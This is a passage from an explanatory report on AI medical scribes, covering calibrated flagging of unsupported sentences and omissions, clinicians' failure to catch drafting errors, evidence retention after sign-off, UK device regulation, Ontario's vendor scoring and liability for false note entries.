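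The guarantee holds even with a bad judge, but a bad judge creates far more work. When the small model Qwen3.5-4B replaced GPT-5 mini as the judge, CARE could meet the target only by flagging every sentence of every consultation note. The number of flags also depends on the model that writes the note. When GPT-5 wrote the drafts instead of Llama, CARE flagged 62.0 percent of the sentences in consultation notes. Bedi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's drafts contain more sentences that the judge considers only partly supported. A hospital that switches to a stronger drafting model could therefore get more flags.

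An uncalibrated threshold, by contrast, risks too many misses. At the common default of 0.5, the document-level miss rate exceeded 15 percent in five of the seven combinations of dataset and detector that Bedi and colleagues tested.

### Why not reject the note, or delete the doubtful parts?

A system could meet the same target by withholding any note that looks doubtful. Bedi and colleagues tested two versions, one based on a note's least supported sentence and one on its average support. Across the five datasets, they rejected between 28 and 84 percent of summaries, including many with nothing wrong. For consultations, they rejected 83.6 and 59.3 percent, respectively. The clinician would have to write most notes from scratch because of a few doubtful sentences.

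In an earlier approach, described in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split GPT-4's answers into separate claims, scored each one, and removed the least certain until the remaining answer was likely enough to be correct. The share of answers with no errors rose from 30 to 80 percent on one set of factual questions and from 75 to 95 percent on a set of mathematics problems, and the answers kept most of their claims. CARE uses the same kind of calibration for unsupported sentences but flags them instead of deleting them.

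Deletion suits answers to general questions better than medical notes. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee covers only the claims that remain after deletion, and an empty answer counts as correct. In a note, deleting a true statement creates an omission. Under the cost rule, a deletion is a silent blank, which is reasonable for an unimportant detail but not for an ECG that reception has to arrange.

### What the guarantee leaves out

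With a 15 percent target, about one note in seven may still contain an unsupported sentence with no flag. Bedi and colleagues chose that figure as an illustration, not as a safe level for clinical use. The guarantee also has several limits that a hospital might overlook.

The miss rate is an average over documents, so it could be much higher for patients with strong accents, for example, and lower for everyone else. Errors can also be concentrated in a few notes. CARE left no omissions unhighlighted in most consultations, but in the worst 1 percent it highlighted none of them.

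For omissions, the target limits the share that CARE misses, not the chance that it misses any. On the three datasets with long sources, CARE failed to highlight at least one omission in 56 to 94 percent of documents. The calculation gives every omission in a document the same weight, so a missing allergy counts the same as a missing comment about sleep. Bedi and colleagues note that the method could weight omissions by severity, but their datasets had no clinically validated weights.

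The guarantee is only as reliable as the labels behind it. In the consultations that clinicians also checked, GPT-5 recognised fewer than half of the note sentences that the clinicians considered unsupported. CARE still flagged 73 of the 83 sentences that clinicians had marked as unsupported across 46 documents of three kinds. But 20 percent of the consultation notes by one clinician's labels, and 27 percent by the other's, had at least one unsupported sentence that CARE did not flag, against a target of 15 percent. CARE also missed an average of 6.7 percent of omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0 percent by the other's. These figures are rough because they come from only 15 consultations. A hospital could calibrate on its own clinicians' labels, but it would first have to decide whose labels to use when clinicians disagree.

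The calibration documents also have to resemble the ones the system will process in use. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated on shorter hospital admissions and tested on longer ones, the miss rate for unsupported sentences rose to 17.5 percent. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that a version of Mohri and Hashimoto's method wasn't robust when the calibration claims came from GPT-4 and the test claims from a smaller model. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models and found that, even without switching models, changing their numerical precision or the randomness of their answers could break the guarantee. A vendor that updates its scribe should therefore recalibrate, even if the clinic and its patients haven't changed.

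Finally, the guarantee doesn't cover errors in the transcript. It also doesn't cover what happens after the flag appears on the screen, so it doesn't apply to *r*. Bedi and colleagues have run only a small study of how clinicians use the marks.

### Does stricter grounding cause more omissions?

With a fixed set of scores, raising the threshold for asserting a value always leaves out more true values. Shrestha and Kim's X-ray results show how large this loss can be. Without a threshold, about 20 percent of GPT-4.1's findings were wrong. Reducing that to 12.4 percent meant withholding about half of its correct findings. Llama's scores were better, and its threshold withheld just 16 percent of the correct findings, though the error rate fell only from 15.1 to 13.0 percent. Reviewing withheld findings takes clinicians time, and any that nobody reviews become omissions.

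Changing the prompt can avoid this trade-off. Asgari and colleagues compared several GPT-4 prompts, with 25 notes for each. They counted an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| Set-up | Unsupported sentences | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 9 (4 major) | 24 | 114 |
| Structured prompt, revised | 1 major, some minor | 10 | 74 |
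| Facts extracted before writing | 54 (25 major) | 47 | 188 |
| JSON output, first version | 4 | 61 | 130 |
| JSON output, final version | 3 (2 major) | 0 | 54 |

The revised structured prompt reduced major errors of both kinds. The first version already required the model to add nothing that wasn't in the transcript and to write "not mentioned" where necessary. The revision kept those rules but used a more detailed template. It required the model to include all important negative findings, always record whether the patient had drug allergies, and mark the status of a problem as unknown if nobody mentioned it. It also dropped a warning that every decision was "life or death". Because these changes were made together, we can't tell which of them helped.

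The JSON prompts improved in a similar way. The final version had a list of writing rules, a narrower definition of a clinical problem and a fixed set of headings. Major omissions fell from 61 to none, while the number of unsupported sentences barely changed. Both the first and final versions included the ban on unstated content, so the gain came from telling the model more precisely what to include.

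Extracting facts first, by contrast, sharply increased both omissions and unsupported sentences. The extra omissions are unsurprising, but the extra unsupported sentences are harder to explain. Perhaps the short facts lost the context that showed who was speaking or whether a plan was definite, but Asgari and colleagues didn't test this. The method may still work with newer models. ASCRIBE, which gives them the transcript as well as the list of facts, produced more complete notes than a standard prompt.

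The revised structured prompt produced fewer omissions than the company's original prompt but slightly more unsupported sentences, most of them minor. This one comparison hints at a trade-off, because a prompt that asks for more detail gives the model more chances to be wrong.

These comparisons don't establish how strict a prompt should be. Asgari and colleagues never tested the same prompt with and without the ban on unstated content, so they didn't measure the ban's effect directly. With 25 notes per set-up, a fall from four major unsupported sentences to one could easily be due to chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the larger falls in omissions. The team also refined and scored its prompts on the same small set of consultations, so the best results would probably be somewhat worse on new ones.

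## Do clinicians catch the errors, and does it help to flag text or ask a question?

Even with carefully set thresholds, some errors will reach the draft without a flag. A clinician's signature on every note, the usual reassurance according to Fox and colleagues, protects the patient only if the clinician notices the error before signing. The most direct test of whether clinicians notice errors used draft replies to patients' messages, not notes.

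### Planted errors in draft messages

Some health systems use AI to draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors through an online portal. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians check these drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians edited the errors out before "sending" the replies.

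On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four flawed drafts, and only one fixed them all. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors. Yet 90 percent called the drafts trustworthy, and 75 percent called them safe to use.

Clinicians may catch more errors in notes than in messages, because they have just attended the visit and can compare the draft with their memory of it. The physicians in the simulation also had no real patient to protect. But a note is usually longer than a message, so an error is easier to overlook. A drafted note is also harder to ignore, because a clinician who discards it has to write the whole note. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals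 in New York City used only 19.4 percent of the drafted messages. The simulation is a good reason to doubt the reassurance, but it doesn't give a detection rate for notes.

### What clinicians change before they sign

In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 UK general practitioners in August 2025, 141 of whom used an AI scribe. Of these users, 44 percent said they found errors in 10 to 30 percent of their notes. Forty-one percent corrected nearly all their notes, and 16 percent corrected a tenth or fewer. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor, but 14 percent rated them significant to critical.

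These doctors could report only the errors they noticed, so the survey can't show how many they missed. A doctor who rarely finds an error may have an accurate scribe or may be reading too quickly. The users were also early adopters, who may view the technology favourably. The survey is more useful for showing which notes need the closest checking. Users reported more errors when several people were in the room (38 percent), when the patient had a complex history (35 percent) and when the patient's first language wasn't English (31 percent).

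Editing records show what clinicians changed, but not what they read. Taylor had editing data for 960 notes from the California pilot. Physicians typically changed 9 percent of the words, and they left 14.9 percent of the notes unedited. Those notes may have needed no changes, since physicians reported no problem in about two-thirds of the drafts they rated. But one physician changed an average of 1.9 percent of the words, while another changed 69.3 percent. Specialty explains part of the difference, since ear, nose and throat surgeons edited far more than family doctors, but some physicians probably also checked more closely than others. Taylor suggests that hospitals track the share of unedited notes, because a rise could mean that physicians have become less vigilant.

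In a larger study, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined how clinicians' edits changed expressions of doubt. They compared 62,811 sections of AI drafts with the final versions at University of California Health. On average, clinicians deleted 3.4 sentences per section and added 2.6, though these figures count a heavily rewritten sentence as both a deletion and an addition. When clinicians reworded a sentence, they added words such as "possibly" more often than they removed them. Their most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly".

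Zhou and colleagues conclude that the edits made the notes more tentative. That would fit one doctor's complaint in the UK survey that scribes' notes "don't capture the uncertainty and art of general practice". But the reworded passages also became longer. In the sections that contained any hedging, the figures work out at about 5.5 hedging terms per 100 words before editing and 5.3 after. Clinicians may just have added detail, some of it tentative. The study also didn't compare the drafts with transcripts, so it can't show whether an edit corrected a mistake.

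Careful review can work. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. A language model's inventions may be harder to catch, because they usually read well, whereas misheard words often look wrong on the page. Review also takes time. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. Most scribe users in the UK survey saw more than 20 patients a day. At 4.5 minutes each, 21 notes would take over an hour and a half.

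### When the machine's answer comes first

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw a suggested rating for each one and believed it came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

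| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than not, although the evidence was on the screen. A clinician who reads a scribe's draft may have only their memory of the conversation to check it against. But rating a mammogram takes judgement, and a radiologist may reasonably defer to another opinion. A clinician has less reason to defer to a draft that describes an examination they never did. According to the review, a language model's fluent text could plausibly make automation bias worse, but none of the studies it covers tested this.

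### Marking the doubtful text

A flag should direct a hurried reader to the text most likely to be wrong. Bedi and colleagues tested this with CARE, their system for flagging unsupported sentences and highlighting omissions. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, each reviewed 25 documents, some of them consultations and others records of hospital stays. The researchers randomly chose which documents would show CARE's marks, giving 37 reviews with marks and 38 without. In each review, the clinician read the source and the AI-written summary, highlighted any important source sentences missing from the summary, and edited the summary.

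| Measure | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Unsupported sentences removed or rewritten | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The 79.0 percent figure includes every omission that CARE highlighted, whether or not the clinician paid attention to it. CARE's highlights alone covered 56.7 percent of the omissions. The paper's figures imply that the clinicians didn't highlight about a third of these themselves. They may have overlooked those omissions, disagreed with CARE, or seen no need to highlight a sentence that was already marked.

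The clinicians' own detection is a better measure of whether the marks helped. It rose from 50.4 to 60.3 percent, but the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.08). One clinician improved from 20 to 33 percent and another from 63 to 76 percent, while the third barely changed, from 70 to 71 percent.

The marks did not produce more complete summaries either. In a GPT-5 check of 70 edited summaries, editing lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinician had seen the marks. Clinicians who saw the marks may have noticed more gaps without filling more of them.

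The flags on unsupported text did no better. Clinicians fixed more of the unsupported sentences in the reviews with marks, but they changed 51 percent of the flagged ones and 58 percent of the unflagged ones. If the flags had caused the improvement, clinicians should have changed the flagged sentences more often. Under the cost rule, a flag is worth the clinician's time only if it makes a correction more likely, and there was no sign of that in this study.

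False alarms may be part of the reason. CARE highlighted an average of 25.1 source sentences per review, and only 17.7 percent of them were true omissions according to GPT-5's labels. Those labels may have been too narrow, because only 15.2 percent of the clinicians' own highlights matched them. The clinicians themselves highlighted about half of the sentences that CARE marked, so even by their more generous standard, the other half were false alarms.

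The study is too small to settle whether marks help. It used an earlier version of CARE and didn't record whether clinicians accepted or rejected each mark. One of the three clinicians rewrote most summaries from scratch and so relied less on the marks. The clinicians also spent about 11 minutes on each document, much longer than a doctor with 20 or more notes to sign could spend. A doctor in a hurry would otherwise skim, so might benefit more from the marks, or might ignore them.

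### Asking a question instead

A question can specify the missing fact, whereas a highlight leaves the clinician to work out what is wrong. In US hospitals, documentation specialists who find a gap in a note already send the physician a written question, called a *provider query*. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, tested whether a language model could write these queries. All of them worked at Amazon, which funded the study.

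Cohen and colleagues first examined why facts go missing from AI-drafted notes. They had a language model draft notes from the transcripts of 3,000 US primary care visits and compared the drafts with notes from the patients' health records. A model then assigned a cause to each missing fact. About a third of the missing facts were only in the patient's chart, and another third were things nobody said aloud, such as examination findings. Another 15 percent were in the transcript, but the drafting model left them out. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a short answer from the clinician could supply about 47 percent of the missing facts. These shares are approximate because no person checked the cause assigned to each fact.

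Their system works as follows:

1. A model drafts the note from the transcript.
2. The model reads the transcript, the draft and any earlier answers, then asks the one question most likely to fill an important gap. The question can have at most 20 words.
3. If the draft already covers the transcript adequately, or no question would improve it much, the model asks nothing and the process ends.
4. Otherwise, the clinician answers in five words or fewer, and the model adds only the new information to the draft.
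5. The model repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches a set limit.

If a whole section of the note is missing, the model first asks a broad question about it, then asks about details such as a drug's dose. It must not repeat a question, or name a drug, test or value that doesn't appear in the transcript or draft. The second rule should help prevent leading questions such as "Was the chest clear?", to which a tired clinician might just say yes. An open question such as "What did you find on examination?" leaves room for the answer "not examined".

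The researchers also used the system to assign billing codes and list medical orders. The table gives scores out of 100. For notes, the score is the share of the reference note's facts that appear in the draft. For codes and orders, both missing and wrong items lower the score.

| Task | No questions | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | Up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, real visits | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 48.8 |
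| Billing codes, real visits | 31.4 | 38.7 | 43.0 | 44.3 |
| Notes, simulated visits with details made vague | 67.7 | 70.5 | 73.6 | 74.0 |
| Orders, simulated visits with turns removed | 51.7 | 59.8 | 65.5 | 65.9 |
| Orders, simulated visits left intact | 70.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 69.1 |

The questions helped most when the researchers had damaged the transcript, for example by changing "Metformin 500 mg" to "same as last time". When the transcript was intact, the questions made the lists of orders slightly worse. On notes from real visits, asking five questions added only 1.9 points, even though the audit suggested that clinicians could supply nearly half of the missing facts.

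The stopping rule may explain much of that shortfall. With limits of one, three and five questions, the system could have asked up to 27,000 questions about the notes from the 3,000 visits. It asked 9,088, so it often stopped early. Under the rule, the model should stop when the draft covers the transcript, but an examination finding that nobody said aloud isn't in the transcript. A draft can therefore satisfy the rule while lacking facts that only the clinician can supply. A fixed question about examination findings might recover more of them, but Cohen and colleagues didn't test one.

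About 9 percent of the questions lowered the score, most often because they asked for something already settled or for more detail than the visit supported. In 40 percent of these cases, the answer contained nothing new but the model rewrote the draft anyway. In another 32 percent, the answer added a detail that the source didn't support, such as a dose or a side of the body. A simple safeguard would be to leave the draft unchanged whenever the clinician answers "no" or "don't know" to a request for more detail.

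Nearly all the improvement in notes came from the simplest questions, which asked for a yes or no or a single remembered fact. Billing codes required harder questions with several options. A clinic that mainly wants a complete note could therefore limit the system to the simple questions, which take a few seconds to answer.

All these gains are probably larger than a clinic would see, because no real clinician took part. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the notes, asked the questions and scored the results. It also played the clinician, with access to the original transcript and the correct answers. A real clinician may have forgotten the answer or may refuse to respond.

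### How many interruptions are too many?

People who see too many alerts, especially false ones, begin to ignore them all. This *alert fatigue* could undo the benefit of any of these methods. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure it, and Bedi and colleagues leave the burden of false alarms to future work.

By a rough calculation, flagging text could give a doctor much more to review than asking questions. At its published settings, CARE marks about 19 sentences in a typical consultation and its note, so a doctor with 21 consultations a day would see about 400 marks, most of them false alarms. A system limited to one question per visit would ask the same doctor at most 21 questions, totalling no more than 420 words. But a question requires a reply, whereas the doctor can glance at a highlight and move on. A single question also leaves every other gap in the note unmentioned.

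Software that offers help everywhere creates work even when the help is optional. In the New York study of patient messages, the system drafted a reply to every message, although 80 percent of them received no response. This is another reason to follow Vera Zúñiga's rule and ask only when the answer could change what somebody does next.

Cohen and colleagues cite studies in which AutoDx and similar tools, which use fixed rules to prompt clinicians as they write, reduced later queries from documentation specialists by 50 to 60 percent. This doesn't show that clinicians were interrupted less overall, since the prompts may have taken as long to deal with as the queries they replaced.

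### During the visit or afterwards?

The best time to ask depends on who knows the answer. The table uses the invented telephone call and the shares from Amazon's audit.

| Where the missing fact can be found | Share of missing facts | Example from the call | What the scribe could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's record | 32.9% | Smoking status, if an earlier visit recorded it | Look it up |
| Clinician's memory | About 47% | Why they changed ibuprofen to paracetamol | Ask before the clinician signs |
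| Transcript | 14.9% | Reception to arrange an ECG | Check the transcript again |
| Only the patient | Not measured | Allergies, if the clinician didn't hear the reply either | Ask before the call ends |

The audit couldn't measure the last group because it counted only facts in the reference notes, which would usually not include a fact that nobody learned during the visit. Questions about these missing facts may be the most important ones to ask while the patient is still present.

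A question during the visit draws the clinician's attention away from the patient. It may also come too soon, because the patient might mention their allergies a minute later. A scribe could reduce both problems by waiting until the conversation is about to end and then asking only about important gaps. In the telephone call, it would ask about the allergy reply.

Prompts could also affect how clinicians think. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, participants saw prompts about missed assessments, such as a patient's risk of harm, as a possible safety net. They also worried that an AI summary could anchor the clinician on one interpretation too early. A prompt that names only the missing subject, such as "allergies: reply inaudible", should be less likely to do this than one that suggests an answer.

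After the visit, the clinician can deal with several questions at once without interrupting anyone, but the questions should come soon, while the clinician remembers the visit. Cohen and colleagues tested only completed transcripts, so their results apply to review after the visit and not to prompts during the conversation. None of these studies compared the two approaches. If the caller's answer about allergies is unclear, the clinician can repeat the question in a few seconds before the call ends. Once the call is over, a clinician who didn't hear the reply needs someone to ring the patient back, and by then the patient may already have taken the painkiller.

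## Who must keep the evidence, and who answers for an unsupported entry?

A patient reading the note or a hospital auditing it can still find an error that the clinician missed before signing. By then, there may be no recording or transcript to check the note against. A link from an entry to the patient's words works only while someone keeps one of these, and health services have good reasons to delete both.

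### Deleting the recording after sign-off

Under the data protection rules in NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, an organisation may delete the recording and transcript once a health professional has signed off the summary as accurate and adequate. It can keep them for longer if it needs to monitor the scribing tool's safety and accuracy.

NHS England also suggests wording for clinicians to use with patients, including a promise to delete the recording once the clinician has checked the notes. A practice that uses this wording and then keeps recordings for audit would mislead its patients.

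Deleting recordings protects privacy, because they can include remarks about relatives and other details that nobody would put in a note, and every stored copy could leak. But the clinician's signature is a poor sign that the evidence is no longer needed. If a clinician overlooks an error, as physicians often did in the simulation with patient messages, the software may delete the recording while the note is still wrong.

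UK data protection law gives patients two ways to require an organisation to pause deletion of a recording and transcript. They can ask for a copy, or they can dispute the accuracy of their data and ask the organisation to restrict its use. Neither helps if the software deletes the recording at sign-off, before the patient has seen the note.

Patients may not know there was a recording to ask for. Healthwatch England, the national patient watchdog, polled 4,039 adults for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). Of the 2,795 with an appointment in the past year, nearly 90 percent weren't aware of an AI scribe being used. Many of those appointments probably didn't involve one, so the figure doesn't show how often clinicians fail to tell patients.

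Hospitals need recordings too. In its separate guidance on adopting scribes, NHS England tells organisations to audit clinical documentation continually and to collect their own monitoring data instead of relying on the manufacturer's. An auditor who has only the note can't tell that nobody examined the patient or that the ECG is missing. A hospital that follows this advice will therefore have to use the monitoring exception for at least a sample of consultations. NHS England doesn't specify how large the sample should be or how long to keep the recordings.

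The health organisation, not the vendor, should decide how to store the data and how long to keep it. Under the data protection guidance, the organisation should be the *controller*, the body that decides how and why to use the data, and it must give the vendor clear instructions on both storage and retention. The adoption guidance lists questions to ask before buying, including how long the product keeps the audio, the transcript, the user's interactions and the final output.

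### Could a clinic keep only the evidence spans?

A clinic could delete most of the recording and keep only the passages that support the note. The table shows what someone could still check in the invented telephone call. In this example, the note wrongly lists ibuprofen and an aspirin allergy, and omits the ECG.

| What the clinic keeps | What a later reader could check | What they couldn't check |
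|---|---|---|
| Signed note only | Nothing against the source | All three errors |
| Note and quoted spans | That the patient said "yesterday" | All three errors |
| Note, quotes and matching audio clips | Also that nobody said "aspirin" | Ibuprofen, which the clinician withdrew just after the quote ends; the ECG |
| Full transcript | Ibuprofen and the ECG | Whether "aspirin" was a transcription error |
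| Full recording | All three errors | Anything that nobody said aloud |

Evidence spans support entries much better than they explain gaps. For "allergies: reply inaudible", the clinic could keep a clip of the question and the noise that followed. But an omission has no entry to attach a span to, and showing that nobody mentioned smoking would take the whole call.

The software also chooses which passages the clinic keeps. If it picks the wrong passage, the clinic deletes the right one. The kept passages are still patient data, so the clinic would have to protect them and include them in its responses to access requests.

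A better compromise might be to keep the full recording until the patient has had a few weeks to read the note and query it. The clinic could then delete everything except an audit sample and the audio clips supporting high-risk entries such as allergies and drugs. How long to wait is a matter of judgement, because a longer period gives patients more time to dispute an entry but worries those who never wanted a recording.

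### When is a scribe a medical device?

Medical device rules could require vendors to show that their products are safe, but most scribes in Great Britain now appear to fall outside them. The regulator, the MHRA, explains in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026) that a product's status depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do. A scribe isn't a device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation, drafts letters or suggests codes for spoken terms. If the manufacturer claims that the same summary "guides diagnosis", the product becomes a device.

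In all five of MHRA's examples of products that aren't medical devices, a clinician reviews the output. The light regulation of such products therefore depends on a review that, on the evidence so far, often fails.

In one of the examples, a product that puts information into structured fields can show "reminders or checks for potentially missing data" and still not count as a device. A vendor could therefore flag the inaudible allergy reply without its product being regulated as a device.

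The position is less clear for a prompt about something the clinician never raised, such as a patient's risk of self-harm. In the adoption guidance, NHS England expects suppliers to have safeguards against users instructing a scribe to "identify missing consultation components", especially if the scribe isn't registered as a device. The distinction may be between a gap in the note and a gap in the consultation, but neither body says this explicitly.

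A product designed to infer peptic ulcer disease from symptoms wouldn't fit MHRA's example of a code-suggesting scribe, which doesn't deduce diagnoses from implicit information. But MHRA notes that unintended outputs don't in themselves give a product a new purpose, so a scribe that invents a diagnosis by mistake is still legally a documentation tool. MHRA still expects manufacturers to reduce the risk of hallucination through design before they resort to warnings.

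NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* adds little independent checking. Vendors certify themselves, and officials make only preliminary checks that the submission is complete. The July 2026 notice still requires suppliers to hold Class I device status, although the adoption guidance now expects registration only where it applies. Class I is the lowest risk class, and manufacturers don't need an outside body to certify Class I products.

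### Errors that patients found

Healthwatch England also collected 44 accounts from members of the public, several of whom had noticed errors that a health professional had missed. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives examples from the watchdog's August warning. One test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage seen in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the condition. Another note recorded advice to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

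A third summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. Patients may be good at spotting such omissions because they remember what the doctor told them to do. They are the only other witnesses to most consultations, though many will never read the note.

These accounts come from people who chose to send them in, so they don't show how common errors are. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians. It wants services to tell patients how long they keep data and whom to contact about errors. It also wants regulators to set consistent standards for whether and how clinicians must check summaries.

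### How Ontario tested and scored its scribes

Ontario's government tested AI scribes before approving them, but the results had little effect on which ones it approved. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, chose 20 vendors that health providers can buy from. The agency gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the notes they produced.

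All 20 approved vendors produced notes with inaccuracies:

- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy or the finding "no masses found", which nobody had discussed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

These figures are the number of vendors with at least one error of each kind, so they can't be compared with the rates per note in other audits. Two recordings are also too few to rank the products. The results may overstate how well the products perform, because the vendors generated the notes on their own premises. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

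The scoring is the more serious problem. Accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, or about 4 percent, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159, or 30 percent. The pass mark was 371 points, with no minimum for accuracy, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still pass. Approved vendors scored an average of 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

The auditor recommended giving accuracy more weight and setting a minimum score. Supply Ontario rejected the first recommendation, arguing that its mandatory and technical criteria together already gave accuracy enough weight. But in the mandatory stage, vendors only had to declare that they met the requirements. Supply Ontario accepted the second recommendation for future purchases, though in its reply it gave security and privacy as the reason, not accuracy.

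Ontario doctors have guidelines on reviewing AI notes, but they don't have to confirm in the software that they reviewed them. The auditor wants vendors to add this step, and Supply Ontario will look into whether it is feasible. The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, responded to the auditor's report by stressing that humans are still part of the process (CP24, 2026). A confirmation button would record a doctor's claim to have read the note, but it wouldn't help the doctor notice an invented finding. It could also make it easier to blame the doctor.

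The official documents pay much more attention to whether someone reviews the note than to what the software gives them to review it with.

| Document | Missing facts or blank fields | Marks for uncertainty | Links to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS England, data protection guidance | No rule | No rule, only a way to mark known errors | No rule |
| NHS England, adoption guidance | Warns about gaps in notes | No rule | Suggests asking whether users can review the transcript |
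| MHRA, device guidance | Allows prompts about missing data | No rule | No rule |
| Healthwatch England, recommendations | None | None | None |
| Auditor General of Ontario, recommendations on scribes | None, though the tests counted missing details | None | None |

A scribe could therefore record every unknown allergy status as "no known allergies" without breaking any specific rule these documents set for blank fields. This would breach the general requirement for accurate records, but that requirement could be enforced only if somebody noticed the error.

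### The clinician, the employer and the vendor

In England, the clinician who approved a false entry is the first to answer for it. The data protection guidance makes the user "responsible and accountable" for what goes into the record and requires them to check the output every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with MHRA to health service leaders, repeats this duty.

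The employer may still have to pay a negligence claim if nobody else is clearly liable or the supplier's insurance falls short. A hospital trust or general practice owes its patients a duty of care that it can't hand over to a supplier. A trust that pays a claim could then try to recover the money from the supplier. In its adoption guidance, NHS England describes liability for AI as "largely uncharted", with little case law.

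How much it recovers would depend partly on the contract. NHS England advises organisations to settle who is responsible for any part of the product they customise, including templates. That could matter in a dispute over a note that records an examination that never happened, because the vendor might blame a heading the hospital had added. The joint letter also advises buyers to secure the right to audit the product and deal with changes in how it works, including when the vendor updates its AI model.

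Some vendors publicly accept responsibility. In a 2025 letter on its blog about its compliance with NHS requirements, T-Pro wrote that the accuracy of its summaries "remains the supplier's responsibility". Such a statement is weaker than a contract, and it doesn't relieve the clinician of the duty to check.

Doctors' organisations have objected to this division of responsibility. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) fears that the MHRA's decision will leave responsibility with clinicians and trusts instead of sharing it within a regulated system. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports critics' concern that doctors must now judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess. But Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical director at the scribe company Heidi, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically, not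 regulation.

Responsibility for an unsupported entry reasonably starts with the clinician, who was at the consultation and knows whether they examined the patient's chest. Training might help clinicians check more carefully, but automation bias affected even very experienced radiologists, so relying on training alone would be unwise. It is also unfair to hold a clinician responsible for a misheard word if the product gives them no way to replay it. The vendor controls whether the product has replay, and the employer decides whether to buy one that does.

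To divide the blame for an entry, someone also has to establish where it came from. A false "chest clear" in a signed note could come from the software, the hospital's template or the clinician's own edit. The recording would show that nobody reported an examination, but only the original draft would show whether the software wrote the words. A trust that wants to hold its supplier to account should keep the draft and the edits for at least as long as it keeps the recording.

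Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026) reports that HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, announced an investigation on 6 August into how scribes in hospitals may harm patients and how people understand accountability for their safety. HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027.

### The lawsuit over recorded consent

Jose Saucedo is suing Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system that began using Abridge's scribe in April 2025. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (De Marco, 2025) reports the allegation that Sharp falsely documented that patients had agreed to be recorded. Saucedo learned that his visit had been recorded when he read the notes from it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*.

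Saucedo filed the suit in November 2025 and wants it to cover other patients too. He is asking for damages and a correction to his records. ArcaMax reports that Sharp declined to comment on pending litigation. There appears to have been no ruling or settlement as of early December 2026, so no court has found that the entries were false.

It is also unclear who or what wrote them. HealthExec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent* describes an accusation that the clinic marked patients as consenting instead of asking them. The accusation could mean that a staff member entered the statement, a template inserted it automatically or the software invented it. Who or what is at fault would depend on which of these happened.

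Even the recording might not show that the patient agreed to be recorded. California generally requires everyone's agreement before recording begins, so a clinician who follows the rule will ask before turning on the microphone, and the patient's answer won't be recorded. To avoid this, the clinician could ask first and then confirm the answer at the start of the recording. The scribe could cite that exchange as evidence, and should leave the consent field blank without it.

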